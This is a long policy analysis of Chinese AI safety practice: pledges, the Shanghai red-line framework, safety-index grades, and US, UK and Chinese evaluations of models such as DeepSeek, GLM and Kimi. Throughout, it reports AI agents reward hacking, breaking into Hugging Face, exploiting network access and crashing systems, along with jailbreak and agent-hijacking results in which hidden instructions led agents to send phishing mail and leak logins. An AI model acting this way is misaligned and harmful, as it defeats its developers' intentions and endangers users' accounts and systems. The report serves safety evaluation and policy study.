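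They have had less success with politicians. An expert group published a report at the November 2025 World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The report warned of threats to "even human survival" and proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments. AI Safety in China found that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address its safety. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend AI projects that could threaten human existence. He accepts that Chinese lawyers don't yet agree on whether the country needs a general AI law.

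A lack of money also limits AI safety work in China. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give between $250 million and $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent Chinese groups have "basically no money". Chinese law puts charities under party leadership and makes it hard for foreign donors to fill the gap. As a result, most safety work happens in state-backed institutes that also have other goals, such as building models.

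ChinaTalk argues that the obstacle is material rather than ideological. This convincingly explains why talented graduates leave the field, but it is a less convincing defence of the government, which wrote the charity rules and could pay for the work itself. A testing institute of 200 people would cost very little compared with what China spends on developing AI.

### Do Chinese and Western concerns converge?

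Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from much of this evidence. Sheehan has argued since 2024 that concern about extreme risks is moving from Chinese scientists into policy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, went further in 2025, writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Elmgren and colleagues note that Clark saw the Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations as close to British and American ones in their methods and the risks they covered.

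The China Media Project replied to both men by name. It pointed out that China's testing standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it every month. The standard's sample questions test whether a model treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. When the project's researchers asked three approved Chinese chatbots in English about programmes to preserve Uyghur culture, two gave only official reassurances. The project also argues that such censorship is itself a danger, because it could help an authoritarian government shape what people believe.

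Clark's sentence is too strong if it means that the two sides have the same priorities, because Chen's essay and CAICT's ranking are both evidence that they don't. But the China Media Project's evidence mostly shows that political control comes first, and severe risks could still be a growing concern in second or third place. The project was also writing in 2025, before TC260 published the two later versions of its framework.

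Sheehan's view is more cautious than his critics suggest. When he asked people involved in the 2025 framework what its new passages on misuse and loss of control meant, they told him the issues were on the agenda but they hadn't yet formed a view. In May 2026 he still believed Beijing had not made up its mind. He had heard that some officials dismissed Mythos as one more cyber problem, while others seemed shaken by it.

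Sacks, in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, also argues that Chinese views are plural. She accepts that party control is central, but describes a CAC-linked report from September 2026 that covers attacks on infrastructure and catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence. By contrast, *Red Lines* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, says the party treats advanced AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. A government can use AI for all those purposes and still want to keep it under control, so the CNAS description does not settle how careful China would be.

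More speeches and guidance won't show which of these readings is right, because a government interested only in its reputation would produce them too. The draft cybercrime law is also ambiguous, because a government that cared only about its own security would still want to stop malicious code that threatens its networks. The planned standard for AI agents could tell us more, depending on its contents. MIIT would want rules on permissions and activity logs anyway, because they would make agents more useful to businesses. But a requirement to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested would be hard to explain without a real worry about loss of control.

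The best evidence that Chinese leaders care about AI safety would be a decision that sacrificed another goal for it. For example, regulators might hold back a popular, politically acceptable model because it could help people make biological weapons. Neither a desire for censorship nor a desire for economic growth would explain that decision. Public funding for a testing institute with its own staff would be weaker evidence, because China could set one up mainly to impress foreigners.

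Motives matter less than conduct in judging whether Chinese developers would be careless. A party that fears losing power has a selfish reason to prevent any AI system from escaping control, and precautions taken for that reason can work as well as those taken to protect others. Motives would matter more after an accident, because the same fear would give officials a reason to hide it.

### Arguments from other technologies

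Because there is little direct evidence, people often argue from how China has handled other dangers. The most careful comparison is with the internet. Sheehan describes a pattern of "control, harness, govern", in which the party first controls political speech, then uses the technology for growth, and only later deals with wider harms. With the internet, China first cracked down on influential social media accounts, then launched a campaign called "Internet Plus", and then passed privacy law and acted against monopolies. With AI, he dates the first phase to 2021–2023, sees AI+ as the second, and thinks the third began in 2026 with rules on humanlike chatbots.

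Those rules seem to have made companies careful. Many Chinese technology companies told Sacks they were worried about complying, and some removed their chatbots from app stores. Gewirtz expects broader regulation to follow, as it did for the internet giants.

The comparison with internet regulation is fairly good, because many of the same regulators and companies are involved, but it is only partly reassuring. Most of the internet's harms built up over years, so regulators could leave them until last and still do something about them. A catastrophe from advanced AI might not leave time for that, and the pattern suggests that China would deal with severe risks late unless an early accident changed its priorities.

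According to NDTV, many people in China think a government that could lock down whole cities during Covid-19 could also deal with rogue AI by unplugging it, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Kendra Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, draws a more pessimistic lesson from the pandemic in the firm's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She thinks China takes AI risk seriously but would probably close itself off after a major incident rather than share what had happened.

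The reassuring argument is weaker because a lockdown restricts people inside the country, whereas an AI system could copy itself to foreign servers. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people abroad have downloaded, either. Schaefer's concern applies more directly to AI, because other countries would need quick and honest information to protect themselves. But the pandemic is evidence of how the state responds to a crisis, and only weak evidence of how carefully a private company such as DeepSeek would test a model beforehand.

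China seems to have controlled the risks of nuclear power better than those of gene editing. It has run dozens of reactors without a known major accident. But in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. Reactors are few, large and easy for the state to supervise, while He's experiment needed only a small team. Training a frontier model is more like running a reactor, because it takes a huge data centre. Once the weights are public, though, a small team can modify the model, and punishing the team afterwards would not undo any harm.

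## What Chinese companies promise, test and publish

Chinese AI companies' own promises and publications are more direct evidence of how they would handle safety risks than China's record on reactors and gene editing. Most leading Chinese developers have signed a safety pledge, but few have published test results that would let an outsider check whether they are keeping it.

### Three rounds of promises

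In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. They promised to decide in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous and what they would do if a model developed them. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). The organisers had also approached other Chinese companies.

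The domestic pledge of December 2024 had much wider support. It came from the AI Industry Alliance, which the industry ministry guides, and its 17 signatories included Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer found that parts of the text closely matched the Seoul commitments. Companies promised to attack their own models to find severe threats (red-teaming), to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to make someone responsible for security. The Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and a line on open-source projects.

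But the Chinese pledge puts much less emphasis on the central idea of the Seoul commitments, which is to draw red lines and plan what to do when a model crosses them. A company could probably keep the pledge without deciding when it would stop. Singer suggests that the government wanted to show it was embracing AI after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive.

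He also thinks the ministry's backing gives the pledge more force than a purely private promise. An earlier pledge from the same alliance laid the groundwork for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, but Chinese law doesn't yet require dangerous-capability evaluations.

Companies renewed the domestic pledge in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign the renewal. Its absence is hard to interpret because it had signed much the same text seven months earlier and doesn't seem to have renounced it.

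In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though they called compliance patchy worldwide. Z.ai still had no published safety framework in June 2026, two years after it promised to set thresholds. Compliance with the domestic pledge is harder to judge, because a private red-teaming exercise might satisfy part of it and nobody outside the company would know.

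### How many publish results

Concordia AI's 2026 report found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside at least one release over the past year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. In an earlier Concordia AI survey, three of thirteen had published results of risk evaluations.

Disclosure has probably improved, but the rise from 23% to 50% doesn't show by how much, because the two counts are not directly comparable. The later count covers fewer companies. If Concordia had dropped three companies that published nothing, the share would have risen to 30% without any company changing its behaviour. The later count also seems to use a looser standard, since "safety results" could include a test for offensive language, and one result in a year is enough for a company to qualify.

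The research firm SemiAnalysis counted releases instead of companies and got a far lower figure, 3.6% of 857 models. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the analysis covered nine Chinese companies, and that 31 of their releases had a published safety result for that specific model. Only nine of the 31 had one at or before launch, when it would be most useful to people deciding whether to use the model.

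Companies like Alibaba release their models in many sizes and versions, so half of all developers can publish something in a year even though nearly all releases come with nothing. SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's result for its smaller versions, and 116 of the 857 releases were research models. It also ignored general statements that a company had tested a model. According to the news site Arab 48, the firm warned against using its figures to rank companies by safety, partly because companies name their versions differently.

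More worryingly, the same SemiAnalysis study found no major Chinese developer that had released a frontier text model with public dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Tencent's report on Hy4, which includes outside evaluations of frontier risks, seems to come closest. The small models that inflate the total of 857 can't explain this finding, because it covers only frontier models, for which such tests matter most.

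### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks at fewer companies in more depth. For the summer edition, the institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, then graded the companies against absolute standards. Each expert graded only the domains they knew and decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

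| Company | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
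| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

One passage in the index lists OpenAI's grade as C+, but OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 required for that grade. Z.ai and DeepSeek have both fallen from the D they each had in the previous edition.

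All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment. The institute found no results on biological or cyber risks for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety tests, which is good practice, but the details of those tests are missing. Z.ai also published the model's score on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether AI can find vulnerabilities in real software, but not as part of a risk assessment.

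None of the three had published a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. They got a little credit for signing pledges, and Z.ai and Alibaba got some for having dedicated safety teams. Reviewers marked Alibaba down for retaliating against an employee who reported a sexual assault. The institute advised all three companies to stop leaving severe risks to the government, an approach it called "complete passivity".

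The institute also credited Z.ai, the only Chinese company to answer the survey, with useful procedures for responding to incidents and for limiting threats from models the company uses in-house. It found Alibaba more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to behave in unintended ways.

The index rewards publication more than its structure suggests. Information sharing is only one of six domains, but the safety-framework grades also rest on published documents. Reviewers judged risk assessment largely from the reports companies release with their models. A company that tested thoroughly but published nothing would do badly in at least half of the domains. The institute admits that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and can't check what companies tell it.

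The grades for current harms are less prone to this problem, because four of the nine indicators in that domain are benchmarks that measure how models behave. Z.ai and Alibaba got a C- there, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta and xAI. This suggests their overall grades exaggerate how far behind they are. The comparison isn't conclusive, because reviewers also marked American companies down for lawsuits and scandals, and similar problems in China might never become public. DeepSeek did poorly even in this domain.

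Publishing safety work doesn't guarantee a good grade, though. xAI had published a safety framework and some dangerous-capability results but still finished below two Chinese companies without a framework. Reviewers judged xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding because nothing linked them to release decisions.

Publication also deserves to be rewarded, because unpublished tests may protect the public but can't reassure a rival government that is deciding whether to slow down. A careful company that publishes nothing therefore does almost as little to support conditional restraint as a careless one.

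Taken at face value, the index supports the assumption that Chinese developers handle safety risks less responsibly than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but not that they do worse than xAI. It leaves out Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax, and several of the most interesting Chinese precautions came after its cut-off date.

### What individual companies have done

DeepSeek publishes detailed papers on how it builds its models but little on how dangerous they might be. Chow, citing one unnamed person, reported in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* that the company had run internal evaluations of such risks. This fits with a public document in which DeepSeek says it carries out safety evaluations and red-teaming, but neither the article nor the document includes a result that anyone could check.

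DeepSeek has also disclosed an unflattering figure. Its technical papers show that users could get around its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI, according to the China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*. DeepSeek says a separate risk-control system solves the problem, which the China Media Project doubts. Still, a company that cared only about its image would probably have left the figure out.

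More of the published work concerns reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, gives the classic example of an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing game. The agent never finished the race. It learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same three targets, which earned more points than human players scored. OpenAI named reward hacking as a main reason its agents broke into Hugging Face.

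In October, *AI Safety in China* (Wagner and Lindblad, 2026) covered DeepSeek's efforts to reduce reward hacking in agents. A June paper by Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that developers can't simply patch reward hacking, because a model that keeps optimising towards an imperfect goal will inevitably exploit the imperfections.

Colville read Chinese companies' technical papers to see what incidents they admit to. The papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. None of the papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured environment or caused a security incident at another organisation.

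This is good evidence that Chinese engineers have encountered early forms of the loss-of-control problem and are working on it. It is weaker evidence that they worry about catastrophes. An agent that cheats on its task is a bad product, so even a company interested only in sales would want to fix reward hacking.

Z.ai went further in August 2026 and delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities linked to the model's debut included some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs with a GLM model if their maintainers asked.

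A delay like this gives defenders a chance to fix their software first. Z.ai lost some time in a crowded market by waiting, so the delay is better evidence of care than a pledge. But it is only a delay, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

Moonshot made a different kind of sacrifice when it chose to weaken the offensive cyber skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, since customers compare models partly on what they can do. Anthropic, the highest-graded American company, had experimented with the same approach when it trained Claude Opus 4.7, according to the Future of Life Institute. How much protection this gives depends on how much offensive skill the model still has, which only tests can show.

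ByteDance's new department is harder to assess. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) places it at the top level of the company, alongside Seed, the unit that builds ByteDance's models. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. But the department reportedly grew out of a data team, and the work TechNode lists is finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data, with no mention of testing for dangerous capabilities. The department's Chinese name probably uses *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", so "data and security" might be a better translation.

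These measures differ so much between companies that an average would be misleading. They are concentrated in the second half of 2026, when Chinese models were getting much better at cyberattacks. This timing roughly fits the idea that developers become more careful as they encounter risks, but a few months of examples, mostly about cyber risks, can't establish a trend.

### The Shanghai framework

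The most detailed Chinese plan for deciding when a model is too dangerous is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, neither of which is a commercial developer. Evaluators who use it ask where people will deploy a model, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. For example, a model that can explain how to make a pathogen is more dangerous on a public website than in a closed laboratory with a few vetted users.

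The framework then sets two thresholds for each danger. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the framework treats as intolerable. Below the yellow line, a developer can deploy the model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, it should strengthen its safeguards and restrict who can use the model. Past the red line, it should suspend deployment, further development, or both.

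The laboratory's researchers call their guiding principle the AI-45° Law. Safety should improve as much as capability does, so that progress follows the diagonal on a graph of the two. Despite its name, the law is an aspiration, and it is hard to apply because capability and safety have no common unit. The red lines are more useful because they mark the point where a developer should stop.

A company that adopted the framework would meet the central demand of the Seoul commitments, but there is no public sign that any commercial developer has done so. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published any framework by June 2026, and their pledges don't commit them to the laboratory's lines. A company might use the framework privately, but it could then move a line whenever a model was about to cross it.

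Elmgren and colleagues called the framework and its accompanying evaluations a significant step forward, but thought China's risk evaluation was still far less developed than that of the United States and Britain. The laboratory and Concordia can test other developers' models against the lines, but they can't order anyone to stop. They may have the most influence through national standards, since the laboratory's director leads TC260's working group on AI safety.

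### Why companies publish so little

Some people in the Chinese industry reject the comparison with American disclosure. They told reporters that their companies were reducing risks in their own way and should not be judged through a Western lens, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026). They stressed cultural context, which is a fair point about offensive speech but a poor one about biological weapons, since those are equally dangerous in every culture.

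The most damaging explanation is that companies have little to publish because they do little testing. A company that had tested a model for severe risks and found it safe would normally want to publish the results, since they would be good publicity. The near-total absence of such results therefore counts against the companies. But some testing does happen, since Tencent has published outside evaluations of Hy4 and DeepSeek reportedly runs internal ones. China also has researchers who could do this work. According to Concordia, Chinese researchers published about 60% more papers a month on frontier safety in April 2026 than in June 2025.

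A shortage of computing power and staff could explain why Chinese companies test and publish little. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* notes that safety evaluation would use the same chips these companies lack. This explanation is plausible for DeepSeek or Moonshot, but less convincing for Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, which also failed on risk assessment and did not return a 35-question survey. Publishing existing results also takes hardly any computing power.

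Commercial secrecy is also a weak explanation on its own, because Chinese companies share an unusual amount with competitors, including the weights of their best models and long papers on how they trained them. A company that shares this much has no obvious reason to hide safety results unless they are bad. Selective secrecy is more believable, since GLM-5's score on CyberGym was attractive to customers, while a finding that the same model could help a criminal would not be.

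Deference to regulators fits more of the evidence. Chinese companies send safety assessments to the government when they register a model, and they may see no reason to write another report for the public. They also respond quickly when the rules change. Alibaba and ByteDance took agent features offline in July 2026 until they could comply with new rules on humanlike AI, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026). A company that breaks binding rules can face fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover and can lose its licence, but it faces no fine for failing to test its model for dangerous knowledge of virology.

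If this explanation is right, companies will test for whatever the state asks them to, and so far that has mostly been content. The Future of Life Institute describes a draft Shanghai standard that lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers of large models but requires testing only for help with cyberattacks.

The think tank CAICT runs broader tests, but companies choose whether to submit their models. It issues certificates and publicises the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT expanded the tests in February 2026 to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. ChinAI had earlier claimed that CAICT was narrowing its tests, but withdrew the claim because it had missed the detailed work on coding models. A CAICT certificate may be more useful to a Chinese company than a long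 public report, especially if the company's customers are state-owned, but it is less useful to foreigners, who can't easily tell how hard the test was.

Open weights partly make up for what developers don't publish, since outsiders can test a model without the developer's permission. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that Fangcun, a Chinese safety company, published an independent assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1. But outsiders who rely on public weights can start testing only after the release, too late for a warning to stop it, and they can't test models that a company keeps in-house.

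Political caution is the hardest explanation to test, because a company that was afraid to publish would probably be afraid to say why. It is plausible, since a report that a Chinese model could help build weapons might embarrass Beijing and give Washington a reason for new sanctions. The clearest hint comes from Z.ai, which built a public ledger of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found. The ledger later disappeared from its website, and Z.ai now says it will publish future findings through state databases. China restricts how companies disclose such flaws, so Z.ai may simply be complying with the rules. Either way, Colville argues, companies that want to be open can only be as open as the government allows.

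A 2025 regulation requires Chinese companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. No comprehensive federal law requires American companies to tell the public either, but OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their agents' break-ins. A Chinese company that lost control of an agent might promptly tell the government and nobody else. So the lack of a known Chinese equivalent to the Hugging Face incident is only weak evidence that none has happened.

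## What tests of Chinese models have found

Outside tests can partly replace the results that Chinese companies don't publish. But they measure the model, and how it performs depends on more than how careful its developer was.

How often a model refuses harmful requests is the closest thing to a measure of its developer's care. Developers train models to refuse, so if a model rarely does, its developer probably put little work into this training. Even a high refusal rate may give little protection, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

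Dangerous-capability evaluations are much weaker evidence of how carefully a developer handles risks. American models get the highest scores on tests of cyberattack ability, and a Chinese model may score lower only because its developer had fewer chips. The developer's response to a high score, such as adding safeguards or delaying the release, is better evidence.

Testers can also give a model tools, such as a browser and an email account, and watch what it does as an agent. A model could refuse every question about malware and still delete someone's files without permission. Agent tests come closest to measuring loss of control, but the results depend heavily on the situation the testers invent.

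### The American tests of DeepSeek

Some of the most widely cited figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

CAISI tested the models with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

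CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email, website or other material that an agent will read while working for somebody else. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents based on American frontier models to follow such instructions. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

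CNAS repeats this figure in the executive summary of *Red Lines*, published in June 2026, but says only that DeepSeek-based agents are "12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions" than American ones. Readers could easily think this means DeepSeek's agents are more willing to help criminals who ask them, which is closer to what the jailbreaking test measured. The summary also describes a May 2025 model in the present tense, although DeepSeek had already released V4. It also omits that the model, R1-0528, was DeepSeek's most secure, which would have made DeepSeek look worse.

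The twelvefold ratio also doesn't show how often the attacks work, since it could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives an absolute figure for a different DeepSeek model. On one hijacking task, V3.1 followed the attacker's instructions 48% of the time, and the leading American model never did. American agents can also be hijacked, though. In a public contest that CAISI describes, attackers hijacked each of 13 frontier models at least once.

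CNAS wants policymakers to judge Chinese systems by what they can do rather than how far they trail American ones, so the ratio is an odd figure for it to choose. By June 2026 the Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late, which helps to explain the old data. CNAS complains about these delays and wants an assessment within 72 hours of each release.

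### How far to trust the American results

CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to win. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". One reaction quoted in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) was that the results confirmed old warnings that "PRC models are easier to subvert". But CAISI had tested only three models, all from one company, which is too few to support a claim about Chinese models in general.

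CAISI's measurements are probably sound, because it has also published results that favour Chinese companies. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, whereas according to CAISI's it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. A developer that chooses its own tests can make a model look stronger than it is, and could make it look safer in the same way.

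A bigger problem with comparing open weights and closed services is that the developers' services for models such as Claude and GPT-5 may filter requests and answers, on top of the model's own training. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using the company's service. A local copy would lack DeepSeek's separate risk-control system. If CAISI reached the closed American models through their ordinary services, some of the gap between 94% and 8% could come from filters rather than from how carefully each company trained its model.

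Filters probably don't explain the whole difference, since DeepSeek reports in its own papers that its models have weaker safeguards than comparable models, including one from Alibaba. The American model gpt-oss also has open weights, so its score alone would be a fairer comparison than an average that includes closed models.

Which comparison is fair depends on the question. A tester should switch off the filters on both sides when comparing how carefully two companies trained their models. It makes sense to test a model in the least protected form available if the question is what a criminal could do with it. For DeepSeek, that form is the downloaded weights.

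In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in two forms. One was Moonshot's own service, with its filter on and the model reasoning before it answered. The other was a copy of the weights on another company's servers, without the filter or the reasoning. Testing both forms is more informative than testing one, but because the filter and the reasoning both changed, comparing the results can't isolate the filter's effect.

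### Tests of later Chinese models

CAISI has published evaluations of at least four later Chinese models, one of them jointly with its British counterpart, AISI.

| Model and date | Capability | Safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks for agents | No results |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier | No results |
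| GLM-5.2, mid-2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 on cyber | Mixed |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Above GLM-5.2 on cyber but well below the best American models | Did not stop cyberattack tasks |

Two of the four evaluations contain no results on safeguards, so nobody can use them to judge whether Chinese companies have become more careful since 2025. AISI's own tests provide some safeguard results for V4 Pro, which occasionally refused cyber tasks but complied after a few more tries.

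The results for GLM-5.2 are the best evidence that Chinese developers differ from one another. CAISI found that the model would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. But it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. Its developer, Z.ai, also signed the Seoul commitments and later released GLM-5.3 in stages. A race argument that relies on DeepSeek's 2025 results may therefore exaggerate how easily someone could misuse a newer Z.ai model. However, CAISI adds that people who run the weights themselves can bypass the safeguards.

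The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused more on capability. In one of its two kinds of task, the model had to turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious step. The best American models ran their own code for about 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

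The other task was the simulated corporate network that AISI also used in its study of open-weight models. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached a point between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models had done so in six and seven. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company with competent security staff would be a harder target.

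Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. The test does not show whether the American models were more or less willing to attack than Kimi K3, because UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the filters around the closed American models to measure their full capabilities. The public versions have those filters on. The test is therefore evidence that Moonshot released a model with weak protection against cyber misuse, but not that it trained its model less carefully than its American rivals did. Moonshot later weakened the cyber skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it seems to have changed its approach to this risk within months.

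CAISI asked models politically sensitive questions and measured how often their answers matched Communist Party talking points. The rate for Kimi K2 Thinking was about 26% in Chinese but only 7% in English. Its rate in Chinese was similar to that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested at the time. Yet R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests that used a jailbreak.

This could mean that DeepSeek worked harder on the content rules it has to follow than on preventing misuse, which would be consistent with the law. The results don't prove this, because models can also pick up official views from Chinese text on the internet. The censorship figures also come from ordinary questions rather than jailbreaks, so DeepSeek's political training might be just as easy to get around as its safeguards against misuse.

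### Concordia's common scale

Concordia AI runs the same tests on Chinese and Western models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers 15 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The platform's risk index rises with a model's capabilities and falls as its safeguards improve.

As a simplified example, suppose the index multiplied a model's capability score by the share of harmful requests it answers. A model with a capability of 40 that answers half of them would score 20. If its successor had a capability of 90 and answered only a third, it would score 30. The developer would have improved its safeguards, but the new model would still be more dangerous. Such an index is much more useful for tracking danger than for judging a developer's care, because a careful company with a very strong model can score worse than a careless one with a weak model.

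The separate safeguard scores are better for that purpose. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, which covers the third quarter of 2025, reports that 40% of models scored above 80 on safeguards and 20% below 60. Only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT families scored above 80 on all the tests.

No Chinese model family matched those two, which supports the comparative version of the assumption, but no Google family matched them either. On this evidence, the clearest divide is between two American companies and everyone else. A race argument that treats all Western developers as equally careful doesn't account for this divide.

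Concordia also tested models for honesty, because a model that misrepresents its abilities or actions would be harder to control. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Honesty was a weakness for most developers, wherever they were based.

In May 2026, AI Safety in China reported that the platform's first-quarter results showed improved safeguards against misuse, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One plausible reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of harmful requests and teach a model to refuse them, but there is no similar list of every unwanted thing an agent might do. If that's the reason, it applies to American companies too.

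Concordia launched a second version of the platform in Shanghai on 19 July 2026, and in August AI Safety in China reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Models had become more capable, especially at cyberattacks. But a new version can also bring harder tests or a different scale, so a severalfold rise in the index doesn't necessarily mean that danger rose as much. The rise also doesn't show that developers had become less careful, because the index can rise on capability alone.

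Concordia helped write the Shanghai framework and campaigns for more attention to frontier risks, so it has some interest in finding that those risks are growing. It also works with Chinese institutions and probably wants to keep their goodwill. These interests conflict, and neither gives it an obvious reason to rank Claude and GPT above the Chinese models.

### What CAICT found, and whom it didn't name

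CAICT's tests are the hardest to dismiss as foreign propaganda because CAICT is a Chinese government research institute. In July 2025 it assessed 15 open-source coding models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI, it rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium risk and two as high risk.

AI Safety in China reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts using requests in ordinary language, and that 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of more advanced attempts to get round their safeguards. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose.

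CAICT and CAISI used different tests, so their percentages aren't comparable, but both found that it is easy to use prompts to get Chinese models to help with attacks. CAISI has a political reason to make Chinese models look bad, while CAICT relies on companies to take part in its tests and belongs to a ministry that promotes the industry. Because their interests are opposed, their agreement makes the finding much more believable than it would be from either alone.

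CAICT anonymised most of the results. Still, only four of the 15 models were rated better than medium, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been medium or high risk. Zhipu and DeepSeek had six models between them, which could include all four of the better-rated models or both of the high-risk ones. Customers can't use anonymised results to avoid the worst models, and outsiders can't check whether the company responsible fixed the problem in its next release. Since the models are public, other researchers could repeat the tests, but only if they had the same questions and scoring rules.

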